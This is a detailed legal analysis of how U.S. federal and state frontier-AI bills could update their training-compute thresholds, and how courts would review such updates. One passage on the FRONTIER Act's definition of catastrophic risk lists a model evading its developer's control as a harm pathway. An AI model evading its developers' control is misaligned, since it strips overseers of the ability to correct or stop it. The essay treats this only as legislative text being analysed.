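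In his dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and warned that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving away power without a check. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, soon suggested as a substitute that an agency's decision take effect only if Congress enacted it, under a procedure that ensured a quick vote. The House passed the REINS Act five times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate did not pass it. The act would have required this kind of approval for all major federal rules.

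### The approval clause in S. 2938

The same idea appears in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Because these duties are so heavy, a court would probably demand detailed guidance before letting an agency change the threshold on its own.

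Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy "may, by a rule, propose a new definition", but the definition has no effect until Congress receives the rule and enacts a joint resolution approving it. This satisfies *Chadha* because both chambers and the President take part. The Secretary could also propose a different kind of definition, such as one based on capabilities. If an agency switched from compute to capabilities on its own, it would face a dispute under the major questions doctrine, but Congress would settle that dispute by approving the switch.

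The clause is weaker at keeping the threshold current. The word "may" imposes no duty, and the Secretary has no schedule or criteria. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would include strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". Congress would therefore receive regular reports that cover efficiency but might never receive a proposed threshold.

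The phrase "by a rule" adds an unnecessary delay, because the Secretary would probably have to complete notice-and-comment rulemaking before Congress could start. Comments matter less when the agency does not make the final decision, so a report would be enough. A developer would also find it hard to sue over a report, because courts generally review an agency's decision only when it has legal consequences. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to review the Commerce Secretary's census report under the Administrative Procedure Act because the report had no direct effect until the President acted on it.

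It is also unclear what Congress would be enacting. If the resolution only approves the rule, a developer can argue that the new definition is still a regulation, with whatever defects it had before. Florida has made this explicit. Since 2010 its legislature has had to ratify any rule expected to cost more than $1 million over five years, and its ratification acts typically state that they do not cure defects in the rulemaking. The House's REINS bills contained a similar provision. Sponsors of a compute statute would want the opposite, which they can achieve by fixing the text of the resolution in advance:

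> By January 31 of each year the Secretary shall report to Congress the threshold amount that results from the formula in this section. The amount takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution with the following text: "The threshold amount in section 3(1)(A) of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is replaced by [the reported amount]."

The new threshold would then be part of the statute, and a developer would have no ground to sue over a mistake in the Secretary's report.

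S. 2938 sets no deadline for a vote. Approval would need a place on the calendar in both chambers, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the President's signature. An administration that opposed a lower threshold could block it by proposing nothing or vetoing the resolution. According to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*, the latest action on the bill was its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

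### California's two designs

California's legislature first tried delegation in SB 1047, which was vetoed. The Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, and the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until the agency acted. According to the digest of *SB 1047*, the agency would have issued regulations every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them before they took effect. The board would have been part of the executive branch, so its approval would not have turned a regulation into a statute.

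The agency would also have set a second threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 operations, for models that a developer creates by fine-tuning a covered model. The bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) mistakenly omits the words "greater than" from the definition of covered models that would have applied from 2027. That definition includes models trained "using a quantity of computing power determined by" the agency. A judge would almost certainly have read the figure as a minimum, but a developer could have raised the omission in any dispute.

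These regulations would have needed a valid delegation under California law. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court allowed voters in Alhambra to tie firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles city and county, reasoning that the voters would be making the basic policy decision themselves. An efficiency formula in the statute would have fit that precedent well.

An earlier version of SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, similarly let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed this power to address opposition concerns, according to the September 11 analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the same round of changes, they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Legislative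 control over the definition was therefore partly a concession to the bill's critics, who had reason to prefer a threshold that is hard to lower.

Only a duty to advise remains. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider input from academics, industry and others. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check and that a developer can apply before training starts. These criteria favour keeping compute as the measure.

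The department's instructions do not clearly call for a lower threshold. Under them, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Developers at the frontier use more compute every year, so the department could take this as a reason to raise the threshold above 10^26. An efficiency index would support lowering it, because the index tracks a fixed level of performance rather than the frontier.

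The first recommendation had not appeared by early August 2026, when the state's register of reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline but no filing. California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so even a report filed promptly in January 2027 would usually change the threshold no earlier than January 2028. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

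The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the procedure makes the definitions adaptable, while noting that the legislature must adopt any update. The Reason Foundation is less sure, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, that the department can persuade legislators every time the number needs to change. Updates would have been easier to make under the vetoed bill but also easier to challenge in court, because under SB 53 a developer has no update to challenge until the legislature passes one.

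The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as that serves the state law's purposes. If Congress let a federal official update a national threshold every year, California's number would usually lag behind. The legislature could instead adopt "the amount in effect under federal law", but some state courts treat the adoption of future federal changes as an unlawful delegation.

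### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause, although the state also created a regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text before the New York State Senate (2026) in January requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report every year from January 2028 and to include "recommended updates to this article, if any".

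The office may also adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider additional reporting requirements, but this does not authorize it to change the threshold, which the legislature wrote into the definition of a frontier model. New York courts would probably judge an attempt to do so strictly. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down broad limits on indoor smoking that health regulators had adopted under a general grant of power, because the legislature had never settled the underlying policy. The office has a stronger case for clarifying what counts as training computation, because the threshold includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and "other material modifications", a phrase that needs interpretation.

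In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts computation the same way New York does. The state's emergency management agency must consult the Attorney General and report by January 1, 2029, and every year after, with any recommended updates to the act. A parallel bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have directed the Department of Innovation and Technology to review the definitions. It went back to the Senate's assignments committee in May 2026.

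| Law | Who prepares the update | First due | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | January 2027 | Regulation approved by a state board |
| SB 53, California | Department of Technology | January 2027 | New statute |
| RAISE Act, New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 | New statute |
| SB 315, Illinois | Emergency management agency | January 2029 | New statute |

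The New York and Illinois agencies could comply without recommending anything, since both clauses contain the words "if any". California's department must at least address whether each definition needs an update. None of the three has to calculate how far efficiency has improved, and a legislature that wants that figure should ask for it.

*Chadha* does not bind the states, so a state could in principle let its legislature approve or block agency rules without passing a law. Idaho amended its constitution in 2016 to let the legislature reject agency rules without the governor, but in 2025 Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down statutes that had let a legislative committee block rules. A drafter who wants to use a committee or a resolution should check the state's constitution first.

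### Guaranteed votes

Congress can make inaction less likely by committing in advance to vote on each update. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the President could submit certain trade agreements with a bill to implement them. Committees had a fixed time to consider the bill, and each chamber then had to vote on it after limited debate and without amendments. The Senate needed only a simple majority to pass it. The same procedure for compute thresholds would bring the Secretary's number to a vote within a few months and prevent a filibuster.

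A guaranteed vote lasts only as long as both chambers want to keep it. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so either can suspend the guarantee at any time, and a court would be unlikely to interfere. In 2008 the House suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days, to avoid a vote on ending an emergency that President Trump had declared to impose tariffs.

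A guaranteed vote also leaves the President's veto in place. But it would improve on S. 2938, because members would have to vote openly against an update, or vote to suspend the procedure, instead of ignoring the Secretary's report. A guaranteed vote needs no delegation, because the threshold changes only if Congress enacts the new number.

### Proposals that stand unless Congress objects

A stronger device lets the official's proposal take effect unless Congress passes a law against it. Congress used this device for military base closures, which most members supported in general but opposed in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, the Secretary of Defense proposed a list of closures and an independent commission revised it. The President then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval within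 45 days.

Congress never blocked a list of military base closures. In 2005 the House rejected a disapproval resolution by 324 votes to 85. Members from affected districts could vote against the closures without preventing them, and any successful resolution would have faced a veto by the President who had just approved the list.

A threshold adopted this way still needs a valid delegation. Under *Chadha*, Congress makes law only by passing it, so its silence does not turn the Secretary's number into a statute. The number's legal force comes from the original grant of power, and a court would ask whether that grant contains an intelligible principle. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit upheld an earlier base-closure law against a nondelegation challenge. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure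 Act did not allow review because the President, who is not an agency, made the final decision. Congress could likewise have the President adopt the threshold, but the delegation question would remain.

The device would also change fairly little, because Congress can already cancel most federal rules by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, so an ordinary threshold regulation stands unless Congress objects. The base-closure law worked because it also set a fixed timetable and used a single list that nobody could amend after the commission had finished. A compute threshold is already a single number, so the timetable would be the main gain.

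The Independent Payment Advisory Board is a warning about relying on such a device. Congress created the fifteen-member board in 2010 to limit spending growth in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. If Medicare's chief actuary projected growth above a target, the board had to propose savings. If it did not, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write the proposal. The Secretary then had to carry out the proposal unless Congress enacted a substitute, which generally had to save as much.

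The board had critics in both parties. No President appointed any members, and spending never exceeded the target in the years when doing so would have triggered a proposal. A lawsuit argued that Congress had delegated too much power to the board, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed that claim as premature in 2014, and no appeals court decided it. The 2010 act tried to protect the board by letting Congress abolish it only through a special procedure in 2017. Congress let that period pass and repealed the board in February 2018 through an ordinary budget law, which it could do because one Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing a statute.

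| Arrangement in federal law | Constitutional? | Does it need a valid delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| An official recommends a number and Congress enacts it | Yes | No |
| A joint resolution writes the proposed number into the statute, with or without a guaranteed vote | Yes | No |
| A proposal stands unless Congress enacts a disapproval | Yes, if the statute gives enough guidance | Yes |
| A proposal stands unless one chamber objects | No | Yes, for any power that survives without the objection |

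Congress can write the reductions into the statute, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January, so that it falls without further legislation or any delegation. With a floor of 10^24 operations, the reductions would end in the fifth year. Each year, the Secretary would report the threshold implied by the efficiency index, and Congress could replace the scheduled number by joint resolution, which would be guaranteed a vote but subject to the President's veto.

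Developers would then have to lobby for a new law to stop a reduction, whereas under S. 2938 they only need Congress to do nothing. They might still succeed, as doctors did after Congress tied their Medicare payments to a spending formula in 1997. When the formula began to require cuts, doctors objected every year, and Congress postponed the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 before abolishing the formula in 2015. A schedule of small, predictable reductions would probably attract less resistance than the cuts to doctors' pay, which grew larger each time Congress put them off.

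## Defending an updated threshold in court

Developers have little basis for challenging a threshold that Congress enacts, but if an official lowers it, a company that the law did not cover before will probably sue. Suppose Congress has enacted the sample clause from the earlier sections, and in January 2028 the official index shows that developers need a third of the computation they needed on the base date. The Secretary of Commerce lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations. A developer that plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations sues because it now has to comply with the law.

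The outcome of a court challenge depends partly on the quality of the update and partly on clauses Congress may have written years earlier. These clauses can determine which court hears the case, how long developers have to file, and which threshold applies if the government loses.

### Who can sue, and over what

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can sue only if an agency's action has injured it. The developer in the example can sue because compliance costs it money. A company whose largest planned model needs 10^25 operations could not sue until its plans or the threshold changed.

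The developer also needs to find an error large enough to put its model below the threshold, which would require an efficiency gain of less than twofold. If the developer proves that the right figure was 2.5x instead of 3x, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 and the law would still cover the model. The Act requires courts to consider whether a mistake harmed the challenger, so the government could argue that this one did no harm. That argument is weaker if the agency skipped public comment, because nobody can be sure what number a proper procedure would have produced.

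The agency's action must also be final before a court can review it. A report usually isn't final while another official still has to act on it, as in the census dispute *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. But under the sample clause the Secretary has to accept the Director's index, so a court might find that the index already determines the developer's obligations. A cautious developer would challenge both the index and the threshold. Congress can prevent confusion over which to challenge by making the threshold the reviewable action and letting the court examine the index in the same case.

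Companies that the law already covers can sue too. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in the debit-card fee case, which the Supreme Court decided as *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), lists many suits by businesses that thought an agency was regulating their competitors too lightly, including one over a competitor's exemption from a general rule. A developer above 10^26 operations could similarly argue that the index understates progress and that the threshold lets smaller rivals avoid costs the developer has to bear.

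### The six-year clock after Corner Post

Unless a statute provides otherwise, a developer challenging an updated threshold files in a federal district court. It can sue where it is based, and it can often sue in another district by finding a local business or trade association to join the suit. This lets challengers look for favourable judges. Opponents of the 2024 overtime rule, for example, sued in Texas.

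The default deadline is six years after the right to sue "first accrues". At least six federal appeals courts had counted the six years from the date of the rule when a challenger attacked the rule as a whole. *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Corner Post* by six votes to three. Justice Barrett reasoned that a claim accrues only when the plaintiff can bring it, and nobody can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act before suffering an injury. The plaintiff, a truck stop that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a fee rule from 2011.

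This means that a company founded in 2031 that trains its first large model in 2033 could challenge a 2028 compute threshold rule in court until 2039. Later updates would have replaced the 2028 number by then, so it would hardly matter. The rule that fixed the method for the index would still matter a great deal, since every later threshold depends on it.

The Court thought the government's fears of endless litigation were overstated. Someone usually challenges an important rule immediately, so later plaintiffs often face a precedent that upholds it. The justices left open whether a company that did not exist during a rulemaking can challenge a procedural fault, such as a deficient notice. If it cannot, it would mainly have to argue that the method conflicts with the statute. A company can also ask the agency to change an old rule and sue if it refuses, but courts review such refusals leniently.

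Congress can set a different deadline. The Supreme Court contrasted the six-year limit with the Hobbs Act of 1950, which covers orders of several agencies and requires challengers to file within 60 days after the agency enters its order, no matter when they are injured. The Act also sends cases directly to a court of appeals, and if companies file in several courts, one court hears all the petitions together.

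### Disputing the threshold in an enforcement case

A developer that misses a short deadline for challenging a new threshold may still be able to ignore the threshold, wait for the government to seek a penalty, and argue in its defence that the threshold is unlawful. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), this depends on how Congress worded the deadline.

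McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of itself and other recipients of unsolicited fax advertisements. The law it sued under applied to faxes sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". While the case was pending, the FCC ruled in a separate proceeding that this term did not include online fax services. Nobody challenged the ruling within the 60 days the Hobbs Act allows. The district court considered itself bound by the ruling and decertified the class, leaving McLaughlin with $6,000 for twelve faxes.

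The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a court in an enforcement case must interpret the statute for itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view, unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to determine whether an order is valid, but Kavanaugh read this as covering only suits brought before enforcement. If a trial court disagrees with the agency, it decides who is liable without cancelling the agency's order.

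Some statutes expressly provide that certain agency actions "shall not be subject to judicial review" in a civil or criminal enforcement case.

| Law | Where to challenge the agency's action | Usual deadline | Challenge during enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | District court | Six years from the injury | Allowed |
| Hobbs Act | Court of appeals | 60 days | Allowed |
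| Clean Air Act | Court of appeals | 60 days | Barred |
| Clean Water Act | Court of appeals | 120 days | Barred |
| CERCLA (hazardous waste sites) | D.C. Circuit | 90 days | Barred |

The nuclear safety provision that *Loper Bright* cited as an example of delegation gives authority to an agency whose orders fall under the Hobbs Act. A drafter who copied both that delegation and the Hobbs Act's deadline for challenges would still leave the threshold open to dispute in every penalty case.

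A bar has a constitutional weakness. In a footnote, Kavanaugh warned that preventing defendants from questioning a rule may violate due process, especially if they did not exist when the agency issued it or had no good reason to sue then. A compute threshold would produce many such defendants, since companies grow into it. Congress can reduce the risk by giving them a later opportunity to sue:

> (g) A person may challenge a threshold amount, or the method for the index, only by petitioning the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days after the amount or method is published. A developer that first becomes subject to the threshold after that period may petition within 60 days after becoming subject to it. A challenge to an amount may include the index used to set it. No court may review an amount or method in a civil or criminal enforcement proceeding.

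The second sentence reopens some old questions, but only in one court, which may already have answered them. The clause would still let a defendant argue that its training run stayed below the threshold, for example by claiming that fine-tuning should not count.

The bar can also protect developers. In *McLaughlin*, the plaintiff disputed an agency interpretation that favoured the defendant. If Congress let private parties enforce a compute law, a developer that left fine-tuning out of its total on the Commerce Department's advice could lose to a plaintiff who persuaded the judge that the advice was wrong. A binding regulation under subsection (g) would be safer for the developer than informal advice, and Congress could add a defence for companies that relied on official guidance in good faith.

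### How agencies have fared since Loper Bright

In court, the developer would probably argue that the method departs from the statute, that the agency should have taken comments, and that it explained its choices badly. Of these, the judge is most likely to disagree with the agency about the statute. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) cites *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that judges interpret statutes afresh but review an agency's own choices leniently. (Mulvey was lead counsel for the challengers in *Loper Bright*.) The government will therefore try to present the dispute as one about measurement, while the developer will try to present it as one about the meaning of the statute.

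The main count of results after *Loper Bright* is Craig's *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2025), which covers decisions that cited the case in the first six months, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. It includes 10 decisions from the Supreme Court, all 111 from the federal appeals courts, 28 from state courts, and the 121 from district courts that discussed the case seriously. It leaves out roughly 150 district court decisions that only mentioned the case.

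| Type of federal action | Upheld | Blocked, returned or invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | 6 | 31 |
| Orders, including permits and enforcement decisions | 54 | 22 |

Courts therefore ruled against new rules in 84% of decisions but upheld 71% of orders. An update adopted by regulation belongs in the first row, but 84% is a poor estimate of its chance of losing. In 16 of the 31 losses, courts only suspended the rule or blocked it temporarily. They vacated the rule in 13 others and returned the matter for reconsideration in the remaining two. Some rules were also the subject of more than one decision. Seven of the 16 temporary rulings involved rules on gender identity in schools or health care, and the 2024 overtime rule produced two losses, one temporary and one final. *Mayfield*, which upheld the previous overtime rule, is among the six wins.

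The study has no comparison group from the Chevron years, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable even under Chevron. It also covers only decisions that cited *Loper Bright*, so it probably overrepresents disputes about statutory authority.

Craig found that courts treated the agency's authority as the central question in 18 decisions on new rules but only five on orders. She attributes the difference to orders mostly reflecting the daily administration of a statute, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. Updating a threshold each year by dividing it by a published index is close to daily administration. The rule that creates this method is more like the regulations that lost in court, so it needs the clearest grant of authority and the most careful record.

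A victory in court may not last either. An appeals court in Washington upheld efficiency standards that the Biden administration had issued for commercial water heaters and household furnaces, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of the Trump administration's position (Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*). A new administration could also stop defending a compute threshold that its predecessor had lowered. A state or advocacy group could ask to defend the threshold instead, but it would need to show an injury of its own to appeal without the government.

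### Vacatur and return without vacatur

If the developer wins, the court usually vacates the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), a vacated rule has no legal effect on anyone. An injunction is an order to a person or agency, and a plaintiff has to meet extra conditions to get one, such as showing that money could not repair the harm.

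A court can also return the update to the agency without vacating it, so that the new threshold stays in force while the agency corrects its mistake. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice, but lower courts generally accept it in limited circumstances. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision, judges consider how serious the agency's mistake is, including how much doubt it raises about whether the agency chose correctly, and how disruptive it would be to cancel a rule that the agency may later restore.

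In a recent tax decision quoted in Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a district court in Washington applied these factors and vacated an Internal Revenue Service notice because the government had not fully considered the relevant interests and alternatives. The court gave disruption no weight on either side, since some uncertainty was inevitable whatever it decided.

A court might leave the threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 in place if the Secretary forgot to answer a comment about one benchmark, because a better explanation could fix that error. It would probably vacate the threshold if the Secretary had no power to use the method, since no explanation could fix that. The government can argue against vacating by showing what would happen before a replacement took effect, for instance how many models developers could release without the required tests.

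### What Trump v. CASA left open

Vacatur may eventually stop protecting companies that did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power under the Judiciary Act of 1789 to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The Court expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to vacate agency actions.

Whether a court can cancel an unlawful rule for everyone, or only for the parties to the case, depends on the phrase "set aside" in section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Justice Department has argued since 2018 that a court should only disregard the rule between the parties. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Corner Post* argues that a court can cancel the rule, because "set aside" meant to cancel when Congress passed the Act in 1946, and appeals courts used it for lower-court judgments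 they annulled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court might look to what judges did with agency actions before 1946, as it did in *Loper Bright*, and that scholars disagree about this history.

Lower courts have continued to grant broad relief. In December 2025, a federal judge in Maine heard the American Hospital Association's challenge to a drug reimbursement programme. According to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*, the judge rejected the government's argument that *CASA* prevented relief for anyone but the plaintiffs. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* reports that, in the court's view, neither preliminary nor permanent vacatur has to be limited to the plaintiffs.

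An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes as a compromise that courts vacate a rule if the plaintiff cannot get complete relief any other way, and otherwise protect only the plaintiff. A developer that sued over a compute threshold could get complete relief from an order exempting it alone. A rival that wants a lower threshold could not get complete relief that way, because the rule that harms it applies to someone else.

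| Court's order | Threshold for the developer that sued | Threshold for others |
|---|---|---|
| Vacatur | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Relief for the plaintiff only | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Return to the agency without vacatur | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

The second row would be awkward for a safety law, since two developers with identical models could have different duties. This happened briefly in the overtime litigation. In June 2024 Judge Jordan blocked the new salary minimum only for the State of Texas as an employer, and in November he vacated it for everyone. A short filing deadline would make this worse, because developers that had not sued within 60 days would still have to obey a threshold that a court had found unlawful.

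If courts abandoned vacatur entirely, developers could still get orders exempting themselves from a threshold that was too low. Companies and groups that thought the threshold was too high would generally have no remedy, so lawsuits would mostly push it up. Congress can settle the question by specifying the remedy in the compute statute.

### The fallback number and severability

When a court vacates an update, it usually treats the earlier rule as back in force, as when the minimum salary for the overtime exemption returned to $684 a week. It is safer to specify the fallback threshold in the statute, as subsection (d) of the sample clause does by restoring "the previous amount".

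This wording causes trouble if the case takes longer than a year. Suppose the Secretary lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and to 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029, and in 2030 a court rejects the method behind both. The amount before the 2029 threshold is the 2028 threshold, which is also invalid. A better version of the subsection would read:

> (d) If a court sets aside a threshold amount, it shall do so for every developer. The most recent amount that no court has set aside then applies, or 10^26 operations if there is none. The Secretary shall publish a corrected amount within 90 days after the judgment.

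If the court rejects only the 2028 calculation, the 2029 threshold survives, because the Secretary calculates each amount separately from the base date.

A lawsuit that delays an update leaves the higher threshold in place. The suit over FERC's lower pipeline index took about two and a half years from order to judgment. If a court suspended an update for that long while efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^26 would end up about 16 times too high. Congress should therefore let the yearly updates continue during a lawsuit unless a court specifically orders otherwise.

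In a severability clause, Congress instructs courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. If a court found the power to update the threshold unconstitutional, the clause would support keeping the original 10^26 threshold and the developers' duties. Without the clause, a developer could argue that the court should strike down the whole law because Congress would never have enacted a fixed threshold that nobody could update.

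The rule that sets the index method needs a similar clause, but it should also explain how to calculate the index if a court rejects part of the method. Stating that the parts are severable does not help if the remaining parts can't produce a number. If a court rejected one benchmark, the Director could continue with the others only if the rule explained how to weight them. If it rejected the treatment of distilled models, the rule should specify whether to leave those models out.

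### Signs of a weak update

A sudden drop in the threshold is suspicious if the Director changed the method without explaining why. If excluding one family of models made the index show a gain of 20x instead of 4x, a developer challenging the threshold would open its complaint by comparing the two calculations. Even an improved method can fail in court, as FERC's lower pipeline index did after the commission skipped public comment. The Director should publish each new index alongside the figure the old method would have given, so that everyone can see whether the data or the method caused the change.

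The Secretary might also lower the threshold further than the index justifies. If the index shows a 3x gain but the Secretary rounds the threshold down to 10^25 as a safety margin, the Secretary has ignored the statutory formula, and a judge can verify this with one division. Sending the rule back for a better explanation would not help, because the statute does not allow a margin. Where Congress has given an agency more discretion, a steep cut is open to the objection from the overtime case that the proxy covers too much.

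Stretching the definition to cover a new kind of system is risky even if the Secretary's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a company combines five models, each trained with 10^25 operations, in one product. The statute covers "a model trained with more than the threshold amount", and the Secretary adds the five runs to reach 5 × 10^25. Whether five models can count as one is a question of statutory meaning, which the judge would decide without deference. Without a bar like the one in subsection (g), the company could ignore the Secretary's reading and dispute it years later in a penalty case. If Congress wants the law to cover such combinations, it should define them or expressly give the Secretary the power to do so.

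## Worked example: the threshold clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a House bill that would let a Commerce Department official change its compute threshold by regulation. The official could raise the threshold above 10^26 operations, and courts would probably uphold a well-explained increase. But the official could never lower the threshold, even though more efficient training methods are a reason to do so.

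### From discussion draft to bill

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier safety duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on AI model development. The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

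The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The sponsors had narrowed the override of state law to the catastrophic-risk subjects the bill covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft.

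The sponsors also changed which companies the law would cover. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the June revenue test, a company with rich investors but no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties. The July bill has three tiers, and the lowest depends on compute alone.

| Tier | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
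| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment |

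Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A change in the compute threshold would affect the lowest tier most, because the spending tests already exclude small companies from the two higher tiers.

### What section 3(f) allows

Under section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated to ensure" that the law covers the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk and no others. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such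 as helping to develop a weapon or evading its developer's control.

When choosing the level, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of training, inflation and the effect on certain companies. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the basis for it. A new threshold takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final regulation is published, and it applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

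At the two-year review, the Under Secretary can therefore only keep the threshold or raise it. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year and Congress enacts the bill in July 2027. By July 2029, a developer would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 when the law passed. By that measure, the threshold would be nine times too high if the Under Secretary left it at 10^26, and eighteen times too high if the Under Secretary doubled it.

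The reference to algorithmic efficiency still has some legal effect. An Under Secretary who wants to raise the threshold has to explain why better training methods do not make the increase unwise, and a court could set the increase aside if the explanation is missing. However, efficiency gains can never lead to a lower threshold.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could undo a mistaken increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and repealing the increase would restore the 10^26 threshold. But a developer that had relied on a threshold of 3 × 10^26 could argue that Congress authorized only increases. Congress should settle this question in the bill even if it keeps the rest of the clause.

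### Why a drafter might allow only increases

The sponsors' summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, gives no reason for the restriction. The wording is probably deliberate, because the summary confirms that the power is only to "increase" thresholds and calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow".

The most likely reason is to protect small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, as saying the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced systems. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published a similar statement praising the bill for tying coverage to large investments and sparing smaller innovators. Because the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test, a threshold of 10^24 could cover a university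 or start-up that ran about 440 Nvidia A100 chips for twelve weeks.

A drafter might also want only Congress to extend legal duties to new companies. An official who can only relieve companies of duties is less threatening to industry, and California legislators removed a broader updating power from SB 53 after opponents objected. Cheaper hardware and larger training runs also favor a power that can only relieve companies, because both bring more companies above a fixed threshold.

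Another possibility is that the drafters wrote one clause for revenue, spending and compute. Inflation is a reason to raise the revenue and spending amounts, and the clause uses the same verb for the compute threshold. Compute needs its own clause because algorithmic progress is a reason to lower its threshold.

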